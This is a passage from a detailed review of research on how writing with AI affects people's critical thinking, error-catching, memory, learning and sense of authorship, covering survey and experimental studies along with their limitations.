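A better imitation could also lead writers to accept more AI text. Several of the professionals worried about this, especially for novices who have not yet developed a style. For two of the six writers, readers thought the personalised passage was more likely to be written by a human than the ordinary one. Those two had accepted 67% and 71% of the personalised suggestions, compared with 41% and 20% of the ordinary ones. Two writers are too few to establish a pattern, but their passages suggest that a text can seem more human while containing more of the AI's wording.

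Most of the writers Hwang and colleagues interviewed saw sounding right as only part of an authentic voice. They also wanted the work to come from their own experience and emotions, and they wanted to decide what went into it. Many said they would rather have AI help with research beforehand or feedback afterwards than have it write sentences in their style.

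## Thinking critically and catching errors while writing with AI

When writers use AI for research, as many of those professionals would prefer, they still have to judge whether what it finds is true and what follows from it. The common worry that AI makes writers think less can mean that they make less effort, reason worse or accept false statements, and these don't always go together. A student may copy a correct figure on bus delays without thinking, while another works hard on an argument that rests on a false figure.

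### How much effort people say they make

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of these (59%), mostly by setting clear goals, refining prompts and checking the output.

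The workers also compared the mental effort of doing each task with and without AI. They reported that AI reduced the effort of recalling facts, organising ideas, solving problems, and analysing and combining information in 69 to 79% of the examples. For evaluating quality, they reported less effort in only 55% of the examples and more effort in 16%.

To check the AI's statements, 114 people mentioned comparing them with outside sources, and 23 mentioned looking up sources the AI had cited. A nurse, for example, checked a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetes patients against her hospital's guidelines. When explaining why they didn't think critically, 83 people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial and 44 said they lacked time. Another 58 had trouble judging the output, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. These counts come from written answers,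 so others may have done the same things without mentioning them.

People who were more confident that the AI could do a particular task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, which would be the difference between a 60% chance and a 43% chance. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task were more likely to report thinking critically, with odds about 30% higher per point.

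Lee and colleagues give four possible interpretations of "less effort". People may do the same thinking with more support, hand the thinking to the AI, or think less. They may also confuse a task that was easier overall with one that needed less critical thought. Someone who has an AI sort 200 survey comments by topic saves effort, but whether she thinks less depends on what she does with the sorted comments.

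In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities about their habits in coursework generally, not just writing. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on routine AI use scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand things.

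Students who trusted AI more also used it more, as did those who enjoyed technology, were comfortable with risk and felt confident with computers. This is a difficulty for science courses that encourage these traits. The pattern also held for students with more AI experience.

Both surveys can show which habits and attitudes go together, but not whether AI use reduces thinking. In Choudhuri and colleagues' statistical model, trust leads to use and use leads to less reflection. But students who already disliked puzzling over a difficult text might also use AI more, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. The researchers describe their results as associations. In the survey of workers, people may have been more confident in the AI and thought less critically because the task was easy.

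Neither survey compared people's answers with the quality of their work, recorded their brain activity or tested what they could do later without AI. People may also be bad at reporting when they didn't think critically, because someone who accepts a false claim without hesitation has no doubt to remember.

### Whether the reasoning gets worse

ASCD's *When Are AI Shortcuts Bad for Student Writing* describes a 2024 experiment in which Stadler and colleagues asked German university students to research and write about the possible risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen. The researchers randomly assigned the students to use either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Those with ChatGPT found the task much easier but wrote less accurate and less nuanced answers. Current models would probably give better information, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller now.

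Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether the timing of a writer's access to AI matters. In the study, 393 American participants each played a city council member. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered to deal with the damage if the council dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and explain their decision in an essay.

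Participants had seven documents to work from, including a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. Some documents conflicted, and some were irrelevant or untrustworthy. The chatbot, based on GPT-4o, could draw on all seven but had no internet access. Zhi and colleagues randomly assigned people to have the chatbot for the first third of the task, the last third, the whole task, or not at all. Half the groups had 10 minutes, which earlier trials had shown to be too short, and half had 30.

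An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of a document's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each invented claim, writing error or repeated argument. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could from memory, and each summary earned up to one point.

| Average score | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in last third | No AI |
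|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Recall, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start wrote the best essays. With 30 minutes, people who started without AI did better, whether or not they got it later.

The evidence for this reversal is strong overall, but weaker for particular pairs of groups. With 10 minutes, both groups that had AI from the start reliably scored higher than the group that got it late, but neither reliably scored higher than the group without AI. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed by a statistically significant amount. The clearest result is that people who started without AI scored three to four points higher with 30 minutes than with 10, while people who started with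 AI scored only about one point higher.

#### Why the extra time didn't help

People who had 30 minutes and AI throughout got an average of 6.73 valid arguments from the chatbot, but their essays contained only 4.42. When people started with AI, their 30-minute essays also contained hardly any more of the writers' own arguments than the 10-minute essays did. The number of valid arguments that the chatbot had not mentioned rose by only 0.07 for people with AI throughout and 0.28 for those who had it early, compared with 1.80 for those who got it late and 2.10 for those who never had it.

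Zhi and colleagues suggest that scores were lower because early answers narrow what people go on to consider. False answers probably aren't the cause, since they found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. A comparison of the early-access and late-access groups offers some support for their suggestion. Both groups had 20 minutes to work alone, the early group after the chatbot disappeared and the late group before it appeared. The early group still averaged 4.51, compared with 5.77 for the late group, though this difference could be due to chance.

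A better chatbot might therefore not have helped people think of more. It could have written them a higher-scoring essay to hand in, but the score would then have measured the chatbot's reasoning instead of theirs.

Recall showed a similar pattern. With 30 minutes, people who had AI throughout remembered reliably less about the documents than people without it. They also correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people without AI. Many who had the chatbot early in the 10-minute task used it to summarise the documents. That is sensible when there is no time to read them, but with 30 minutes, a summary can lead people to skip documents they had time to read.

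#### One-sided arguments

Working without AI had a drawback too, since people given more time argued more one-sidedly. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the numbers of valid arguments for and against the company's offer. Among people without AI, it was 2.49 in the 10-minute task and 4.41 in the 30-minute task. People who had 30 minutes and late access to AI scored 3.42, although they made about as many arguments as people who had 30 minutes without AI.

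The drafts suggest how this happened. Of the 48 people with late access and 30 minutes, 15 made their essay less one-sided after the chatbot appeared. Eight of them had argued only against the offer. They added an average of 2.22 arguments for it that the chatbot had also mentioned. One had read the documents, made a decision and written the essay before asking the chatbot for the pros and cons.

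People with AI throughout were also less one-sided than people without it, at 3.34, but they made fewer arguments. An essay with three arguments against the offer and none for it scores 3, while one with six against and two for scores 4, so an essay with fewer arguments can look more balanced. A one-sided essay can also be right if most of the good arguments are on one side.

#### What the timing result means for writers

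Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking after the task hardly differed between the groups, even though their essays and recall did. This is another reason not to treat surveys as evidence of how well people reason. If people can lose a third of what they would have remembered without rating themselves any lower, a student may honestly report that AI hasn't affected her thinking even if it has.

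The experiment is also the closest there is to a test of Naaman's habit of writing down his own thoughts before turning to AI, and it supports the habit when there is enough time. Zhi and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of creative writing by Qin and colleagues, in which the ideas of people who used an LLM throughout were less original than those of people who used it only in the second half.

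A writer with ten minutes before a council meeting may do better to ask the AI first, but one with an afternoon has reason to read the documents and draft her own answer before asking what she has left out. The experiment used one task with paid volunteers, and another LLM graded the essays. On a sample of 100 participants, its judgments of whether an essay contained a given argument matched a human grader's about 95% of the time. The scoring rewarded finding arguments in documents, so the results may not apply to writing from personal experience or to essays that need one original idea.

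### Accepting wrong answers

Since the chatbot in the council experiment was reliable, the results don't show how often people accept false output. Shaw and Nave (2026) measured this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* by planting errors. Across three experiments and a small online sample, 1,372 people answered seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

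Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot and were free to give any answer. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

Both 80% and 73% circulate as the share of wrong answers that people accept, and both come from this paper:

- **79.8%** is from the first experiment. It is the share of puzzles on which people accepted the chatbot's answer, out of those where they consulted it and it was wrong.
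- **73.2%** combines all the experiments and again counts only puzzles where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In another 19.7% of these cases, people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle correctly. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

Neither figure is a share of all puzzles or of all people. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on only about 53% of the puzzles for which it would give a wrong answer, so they accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

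Some of the people who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it, because the planted answer was the intuitive one. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. By this comparison, the wrong answers lowered the solve rate by about 14 percentage points, which is a serious loss but much smaller than one would expect from the finding that 80% accepted wrong answers.

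Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The label goes a little beyond what they measured, because an accepted answer doesn't show whether someone copied it at once or thought about it and was persuaded by the explanation. Both count as over-reliance here, but a reminder to stop and think might help only in the first case.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence didn't reliably fall when people happened to receive more wrong answers. People were more likely to accept the chatbot's errors if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test.

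#### Time pressure, incentives and feedback

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. With the same limit, people who used the chatbot regularly solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. AI can make up for a lack of time, as it did in the council experiment, but when it is wrong, people can do worse than they would on their own.

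In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people with neither incentives nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

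The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. Even with both, people did much worse when the chatbot was wrong (45.5% of puzzles solved) than when they worked without it (64.2%).

A writer can have strong incentives to be accurate, but she seldom gets such feedback. Nobody tells the head teacher, a second after she accepts a sentence about refunds, that it is false. An explanation from the AI may not be a good substitute, since explanations alone don't solve over-reliance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as making people wait for the AI's output reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. A writer can do much the same by writing down the answer she expects before she asks the AI.

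#### From puzzles to writing

These participants were answering puzzles, not writing. A puzzle contains everything needed to find its one correct answer, but a reader may not be able to tell a false date from a true one using the essay alone, which could make errors harder to catch in writing. But a writer can look things up, and may also know the subject and care more about the result than someone answering puzzles for a few dollars.

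The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a current model would be on such puzzles. People may have expected it to be nearly always right, and following such a source can be sensible. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. The experiments show that people often fail to catch a confident error, but the 73% and 80% figures can't be used to estimate how many false sentences end up in AI-assisted essays.

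### When AI makes writing more demanding

A June 2026 study from Iowa State University was more hopeful, concluding that students who write with AI may need to think more carefully about their work, not less. Abram Anders and Emily Dux Speltz followed 38 undergraduates from 22 subjects who took an experimental course on AI and writing in autumn 2023 or autumn 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post, the researchers analysed what the students wrote about their experience after AI writing exercises and projects they had designed themselves.

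This is plausible, because an AI can produce five versions of a paragraph in seconds, but someone still has to know the paragraph's purpose to choose one. The survey of workers also somewhat supports this, since AI saved effort least often on evaluation.

However, the evidence comes from students' own accounts, which have the same weakness as the surveys. The course also taught them to work with AI and asked them to reflect on it, so they probably thought about their choices more than somebody rushing to finish an essay would. The Jerusalem Post mentions no comparison group. The models of 2023 and 2024 may have needed more correction than current ones.

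The study suggests that using AI well takes judgment. This doesn't really contradict the experiments, since Shaw and Nave's results show that people with a chatbot often don't exercise that judgment. A course like the one at Iowa State might help people do so, but researchers would need to test whether its students catch more errors than others do.

### When the model doesn't know

How much checking a text needs depends partly on how often the model guesses instead of answering "I don't know." Its guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the factual questions that it either gets wrong or answers with "I don't know."

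A guess rate of 60% would mean that a model guesses on 60% of the questions it can't answer, not that 60% of its statements are false. Suppose two models each know the answers to 80 out of 100 questions. If one guesses on 60% of the other 20, it gives 12 wrong answers, while if the other guesses on 5%, it gives one. A model that guesses often but knows a lot can make fewer errors than a cautious one that knows little.

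The main problem for a writer is that a model's guess can look just like an answer based on information it has. If she asks an assistant with a high guess rate when the first pedestrian street in her region opened, she should check the date, especially since the model may well lack such a local fact. An answer from an assistant with a low guess rate is better evidence that the model has the information, though the answer can still be wrong.

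A guess rate is based on factual questions, so it doesn't measure how often a model misreads a source, leaves out an important objection or draws the wrong conclusion from correct facts. A writer who picks a model that rarely guesses still has to check its reasoning.

### Signs of over-reliance

Whether a writer leaves AI text unedited or pastes it in is an unreliable sign of over-reliance. As Lee and colleagues point out, she may leave a passage unedited because she checked it carefully and found it good. A text with nothing pasted in may also still depend heavily on AI. In the council experiment, only 4 to 15% of the people with a chatbot copied directly from it, depending on the group, but those who had used it from the start still benefited little from the extra time.

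**The writer can't say what her sources argue.** In a 30-minute task with seven documents, people who had AI throughout remembered less about the documents and were worse at judging which to trust. A teacher can ask a student to put the essay away, summarise two of her sources and say which she trusts less and why. A few gaps in her memory prove little, because even people without AI remembered only about three of the documents.

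**More time brings no new points.** Zhi and colleagues found that people who started with AI added almost no arguments of their own when they had 20 more minutes. A writer can check for this by marking the arguments in her draft that also appear in the chat. If another hour of work has only improved the wording of the AI's points, she could close the chat, reread a source and look for a point the AI missed.

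**The student is sure of a claim but can't say how she checked it.** In the puzzle experiments, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even though the chatbot was often wrong. A teacher can pick an important sentence and ask, "How do you know?" A good answer would name a source or work through the reasoning. "The AI explained it" isn't enough, because the wrong answers in those experiments also came with explanations.

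**The writer treats right and wrong output alike.** Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers only about 7.5 percentage points more often than correct ones when they had no incentives or feedback, compared with 34.5 points when they had both. A teacher can test for this by handing out an AI-written page with several planted errors and counting the errors students catch and the correct statements they reject. Going over the answers right away also gives students the feedback that ordinary writing lacks.

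**Students who used ChatGPT to write about sunscreen, an unfamiliar subject, found the task easier but did it worse.** Ease is harmless when a writer knows the subject well enough to spot mistakes quickly, but otherwise it may mean that she has skipped the difficult part. Dozens of the workers in the survey said they had trouble judging the AI's output.

**The writer skips checks because the AI is usually good at this kind of task.** In the survey, greater confidence in the AI went with less critical thinking. That confidence may be justified for rewording an email, but it doesn't justify trusting a reference or quotation in the same text. Invented quotations have appeared in published books and court filings. Before handing in a text, the writer can list its names, dates, figures, quotations and references and note where she confirmed each one. Many blanks in the list mean she has been relying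 on the AI without checking.

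## What writers remember and can do afterwards without AI

Remembering a text and being able to write well without AI are separate outcomes, and studies that seem to conflict have often measured different ones. A writer can check every date and reference in a text that AI helped her write and still be unable to recall its argument the next day. She may also find the next text harder to write alone, or easier if the AI has shown her how to write better.

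### Remembering one's own essay

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of what writers remember. Over four months, it followed 54 people in three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with an LLM, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person used the same method for three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 participants from the LLM and no-tools groups swapped methods.

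People in the LLM group had more trouble quoting from their essays minutes after writing them. They also felt the least ownership of their essays, while people who wrote without tools felt the most.

Kosmyna and colleagues used electrode caps to record the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), and estimated connectivity, or how strongly activity in one brain area is statistically linked to activity in another. They report that connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used the LLM. In the fourth session, people who had stopped using the LLM showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. The researchers interpret this as a sign of under-engagement and call the build-up of such effects "cognitive debt".

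Headlines then claimed that ChatGPT makes people dumber. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, Kosmyna replied that the study had not found this, only a change in brain activity during one task. She also told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. A person whose brain works less hard on an essay may be learning less or may just have an easier task.

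#### What survives the critique

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Kosmyna*, welcome the research but argue that it supports more cautious conclusions. They calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The more common standard of 80% would require roughly 100 participants on the same assumptions, still almost twice as many as took part. Small studies can miss real effects and tend to overestimate the effects they find.

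Some of the EEG differences may also be due to chance, because Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 separate analyses of pairs of electrodes. If no real differences existed, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 50 significant results. They mention correcting for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how strict the correction was or whether it covered every test.

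They also point out that a "significant connection" in the paper is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting such connections doesn't measure overall brain activity. By the same count, the LLM group showed more engagement than the group without tools in one frequency band, which doesn't fit the reported ranking.

The fourth session can't settle whether it is better to write alone first and use AI later, because it had only 18 people and the paper gives opposite accounts of the result. The results section reports that people who moved from the LLM to no tools quoted their essays more accurately, while the discussion gives the advantage to people who moved from no tools to the LLM. The abstract agrees with the discussion, and *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a paper about AI in scholarship, repeats that version.

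The quoting result from the earlier sessions is more solid. Stanković and colleagues accept that the LLM group did significantly worse than both other groups, but emphasise that people who used a search engine did no worse than people who used no tool. This counts against the idea that memory suffers in proportion to the help people get from any tool. A likely explanation is that people using a search engine still have to compose their own sentences, whereas an LLM can supply them. LLM users would then have trouble quoting their essays because they hadn't composed the sentences.

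If so, a better model wouldn't solve the problem, because the writer still wouldn't have composed the sentences it produced. But the result concerns exact wording, which few people need to remember from their own essays. The researchers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a more useful test of memory, but Stanković and colleagues say the researchers did not report the answers.

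The lower sense of ownership also seems believable. But as the critique notes, people who wrote less of an essay themselves may simply have reported that accurately, in which case the finding doesn't show a psychological harm from using AI.

The project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* calls the study preliminary and lists several limits. One that matters particularly for co-writing is that the researchers did not separate finding ideas from writing sentences, so they can't say which kind of help affected memory. Neither an independent replication nor a reply to the critique seems to have appeared yet.

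#### Remembering the content for longer

*When disclosure rules are not enough* summarises a randomised study by Barcaui that tested what undergraduates remembered of the subject itself. Students who had unrestricted access to ChatGPT while studying scored lower on a test 45 days later than students who used traditional methods. The study didn't measure how they studied, so it can't show whether they read less, thought less or practised recalling less. People who had AI throughout the 30-minute council task also had poorer recall.

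Whether this matters depends on what the writer has to do next. If a parent phones about the cancelled trip, the head teacher can open her letter and look up the refund date. The student who wants to close the town centre to cars may have to defend her proposal at a public meeting, where she can't search her essay for an answer every time somebody objects.

### Learning from practice with AI

Lira and colleagues tested how using AI affects people's ability to write without it. In their experiments on cover letters, using AI made people learn more, although 62% of the young Americans they surveyed agreed that it makes people learn less.

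In the main experiment, 2,238 people first spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter. They then had a short lesson on five rules for professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to navigate. The researchers randomly assigned participants to practise on another letter with an AI tool, practise on it alone, or skip the practice. The tool rewrote text according to the five rules at the press of a button. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI. They had a financial incentive to do well, and copying and pasting was restricted.

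People who had practised with AI wrote better letters without it, averaging 5.01 out of 10, compared with 4.53 for people who had practised alone and 4.41 for people who hadn't practised.

The difference between the first two groups is an effect size of *d* = 0.38. This is the difference between their average scores (0.48 points) divided by the standard deviation (about 1.26), which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who practised with AI would beat about 65% of those who practised alone. The groups still overlap a great deal. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had practised with AI would write the better letter about 61% of the time.

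The advantage was just as large a day later, at *d* = 0.41. Eighty-seven percent of the people invited to this second test took it, and the dropout rate was similar in all groups.

People reported putting less effort into practising with AI, and they spent less time on it (3.7 minutes compared with 4.2). The paper also reports that they made roughly a quarter as many keystrokes, but its supplement gives averages of 383 with AI and 431 without, a reduction of only 11%. The gap was larger on the planned logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to people who typed a great deal. People therefore did type less with AI, but the figure of a quarter is doubtful. Still, 95% changed something in the AI's version before submitting it.

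When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% wrongly predicted that practising alone would teach participants more.

#### Compared with professional editors

A second experiment, with 2,997 people, compared AI with stronger alternatives. Everyone wrote a practice letter alone, then came back later to improve it with the AI tool, Google Search or a professional editor. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience and provided comments and a rewritten letter.

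On the unaided test that followed, people who had used AI scored higher than those who had used Google (*d* = 0.46) and slightly higher than those who had worked with an editor's feedback (*d* = 0.20). The quality of the editors' edits rose over time, so they don't seem to have got careless as they went through the letters.

This doesn't show that AI teaches writing better than an experienced editor. The score measured the five rules the tool was designed to apply, and an editor may improve a letter in ways those rules don't cover. When other people read the test letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, the AI and editor groups did equally well.

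#### A good example was enough

The third experiment shows that much of the benefit comes from reading the AI's writing. Some of its 2,003 participants practised with the tool, some practised alone, and some only read a letter that the AI had rewritten. The readers edited nothing and spent about two minutes less than the tool users, but they did as well on the unaided test. They also did better than those who had practised alone (*d* = 0.37), and this advantage lasted until the next day.

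So people could learn just by seeing what a good letter looked like, without conversing with an AI or even pressing a button. The researchers hadn't labelled the example as AI-written, and a teacher could hand out a similar one on paper. The experiment had no group that read an equally good letter by a person, so it doesn't show that people learn more from AI examples than from human ones. An AI's practical advantage is that it can produce an example for almost any task within seconds. People who searched Google could look for examples too, but had to find ones that illustrated the rules they'd just learned.

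AI's advantage over solitary practice also becomes less surprising. In the main experiment, people who practised alone did hardly better than people who skipped practice, and the small difference could be due to chance. Those who practised alone had received one AI-generated suggestion about their letter but had not seen a full model answer, so their effort did little to show them what to do differently.

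#### What the letters' scores measured

The researchers had GPT-4o score the letters on the same five rules that the tool applied. A tool that follows these rules has an obvious advantage as a teacher of them, and the gains were uneven:

| Rule | Practised alone | Practised with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use fewer words and ideas | 3.84 | 4.12 | 0.28 |
| Make reading easy | 6.03 | 6.21 | 0.18 |
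| Make navigation easy | 5.56 | 6.17 | 0.61 |
| Use suitable formatting | 2.76 | 3.86 | 1.10 |
| Make responding easy | 4.45 | 4.66 | 0.21 |

Formatting accounts for nearly half of the total gain, and formatting and navigation together account for more than 70%. In one example from the paper, the tool turned a cover letter with long, dense sentences into short paragraphs and a list of labelled strengths. Someone can copy that layout after seeing it once. Knowing it is useful for cover letters, but it won't help a student find a flaw in her argument about traffic.

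Using GPT-4o as the judge is a smaller concern. Its scores agreed with two human raters' scores about as well as the raters agreed with each other. When Claude scored the letters instead, people who had practised with AI still did better, though the effect fell from 0.38 to 0.28.

The interview choices partly answer the objection about the five rules, because the people choosing could prefer a letter for any reason and didn't know how the applicants had practised. In the main experiment, letters by people who had practised with AI won 54% of their comparisons, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone and 47% for people who hadn't practised. So readers also preferred the letters by people who had practised with AI, but only slightly. They may also have been responding to the layout, and their choices were only weakly correlated with the scores on the five rules (0.29).

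Two other features of the study limit how far its result generalizes. Everyone had just had a lesson on the rules, so the AI's letter illustrated rules they already knew in the abstract. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter without such a lesson may not notice why it is better. Participants also used the tool only once, to rewrite a letter they had been given, so they didn't have to decide what to say. The test came one day later, so it can't show what happens to people who let AI write their letters for a year.

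### Doing worse when the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found the opposite pattern in mathematics and reading. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked without AI. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on the same three problems alone.

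People who used AI did better while they had it but worse afterwards. They were also more likely to skip the final problems, which Liu and colleagues treat as a measure of persistence. The table gives the results for these problems after the researchers excluded people who failed basic checks of attention or ability.

| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved without AI before | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI before |
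|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers, so more of them may have stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone's ability before the AI appeared, and the gap in solved problems was six percentage points instead of 17, which is still a noticeable loss after a quarter of an hour.

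How people used the AI also mattered. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The few who had the AI but said they hadn't used it did best, at 89%.

Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who made each choice. The groups did about equally well on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed differences in ability or patience. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, but a version designed to guide them towards the answer reduced the harm.

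The skipping is hard to apply to real writing. Participants were paid the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so they lost no money by giving up. Someone writing a job application has more reason to persist. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. That could also happen to someone who writes alone after months of getting instant drafts from AI, but the experiments tested people immediately after the AI was removed and don't show whether the reluctance lasts even an hour.

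### Why the results differ

The simplest difference is what the AI's output shows the learner. A rewritten cover letter shows most of what made it better, such as a shorter opening and a list of strengths, but the answer to a fraction problem, say 5/12, doesn't show how to get there. Lira and colleagues make the same point and doubt that examples would help as much in mathematics or programming.

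Writing involves both kinds of task. A student can see from an AI's version that her paragraph works better with its main claim at the start, but she can't see how the AI chose that claim, which objections it left out or whether its sources support it. The cover-letter result is therefore better evidence about learning layout and style than about learning to argue. The reading experiment is more relevant to learning to argue, because a writer has to understand her sources before she can argue from them.

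The experiments also differed in how much people could learn without AI. In the fraction experiments, they worked through the problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People who copied the AI's answer got the problem right but missed that practice and correction. In the main cover-letter experiment, people who practised alone never saw a well-written version of the letter, while the AI showed one to the other group. AI seems to help people learn when it adds a good example to practice that would otherwise teach little, and to do harm when it replaces practice that was working.

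All of this is consistent with the finding that people have trouble quoting essays they wrote with an LLM. A job applicant might forget every sentence of a letter the AI rewrote but still learn from it to put her strengths in a list next time. Someone studying for an exam needs to remember the content more than the technique, because the examiner will ask about the subject.

The order of work may also matter. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes an experiment on creative problem-solving in which people with free use of ChatGPT did better while they had it but lost the advantage when they worked alone. The people who did best alone had first come up with their own ideas and then used ChatGPT to improve and evaluate them. Lira and colleagues cite similar evidence that people learn more when they try something before turning to AI than when they do the reverse. In their main experiment,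 however, people learned from the tool even though only 10% changed the practice letter before giving it to the AI. A first attempt may matter less when people can see the lesson in the example.

A writer who wants to improve can combine these findings by writing a paragraph herself, asking the AI for its own version, and working out what it changed and whether each change is an improvement. Then she closes the chat and applies what she learned to a new paragraph. If she only accepts the AI's version, she gets a better paragraph but may not notice why it is better. Teachers most need an experiment that tests this whole routine on essays over several months, but none has been done.

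A student can't reliably judge from her own impression whether she is learning. People who practised writing cover letters with AI learned more than those who practised alone, but the two groups rated their learning and skill about the same. Park and colleagues saw writers lose confidence while using AI, but didn't test whether the writers had also lost ability. A teacher can check what a student has learned by setting a short writing task on a new subject, without AI, at least a few days later. To test memory too, the teacher can ask the student to explain the earlier essay's argument without looking at it.

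## How well writers judge their own share

Writers can misjudge how much they contributed to a text, just as they can misjudge what they learned from writing it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) found that people name themselves as the author of a text that they feel belongs to an AI.

### Signing a text that feels like the AI's

In the first of its two studies, in July 2022, 30 people each posted four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York on a blog-style website. They wrote one themselves, edited one by GPT-3 by changing up to 30 words, chose one from three GPT-3 texts, and posted one exactly as GPT-3 wrote it. Then they rated who each text should belong to, on a scale from −50 (me) to 50 (the AI).

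People mostly felt that the AI postcards belonged to the AI. Editing a postcard or choosing it from three didn't reliably make it feel more like their own than just receiving it. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned AI in the author field.

In the second study, 96 people each received a finished postcard and chose its author from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". Of these, 71 (74%) credited the AI, compared with seven of 30 for the same kind of postcard in the first study. Many people in the first study may have left the AI out because they didn't think of it when filling in an empty author box. Bylines depend heavily on the form used to collect them, so they are a poor guide to what people think they contributed. Even in the second study, people who felt that the text belonged to the AI were only slightly more likely to credit it (a correlation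 of 0.24).

The same 96 people also posted a card supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, but actually taken from the same pool of AI texts. People felt slightly more ownership of the card when they thought an AI had written it, although they had contributed nothing in either case. More people credited Sasha (79) than the AI (71). Draxler and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic is larger than these counts allow, so the difference is less certain than reported.

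The postcards described a trip nobody had taken, and nobody would receive them, so people may think harder about the byline on a report. But participants filled in the author field right after getting the text, so forgetting can't explain why they left the AI out.

### Comparing writers' estimates with the log

In *When AI Blurs the Boundaries of Contribution*, Treuillier and Lalanne (2026) used the CoAuthor dataset to compare writers' own view of their share with a record of it. They introduced the term "authorship calibration" for how closely the two match, and found that it varied a great deal. People who relied heavily on AI tended to misjudge their authorship, while those who used it less were more accurate.

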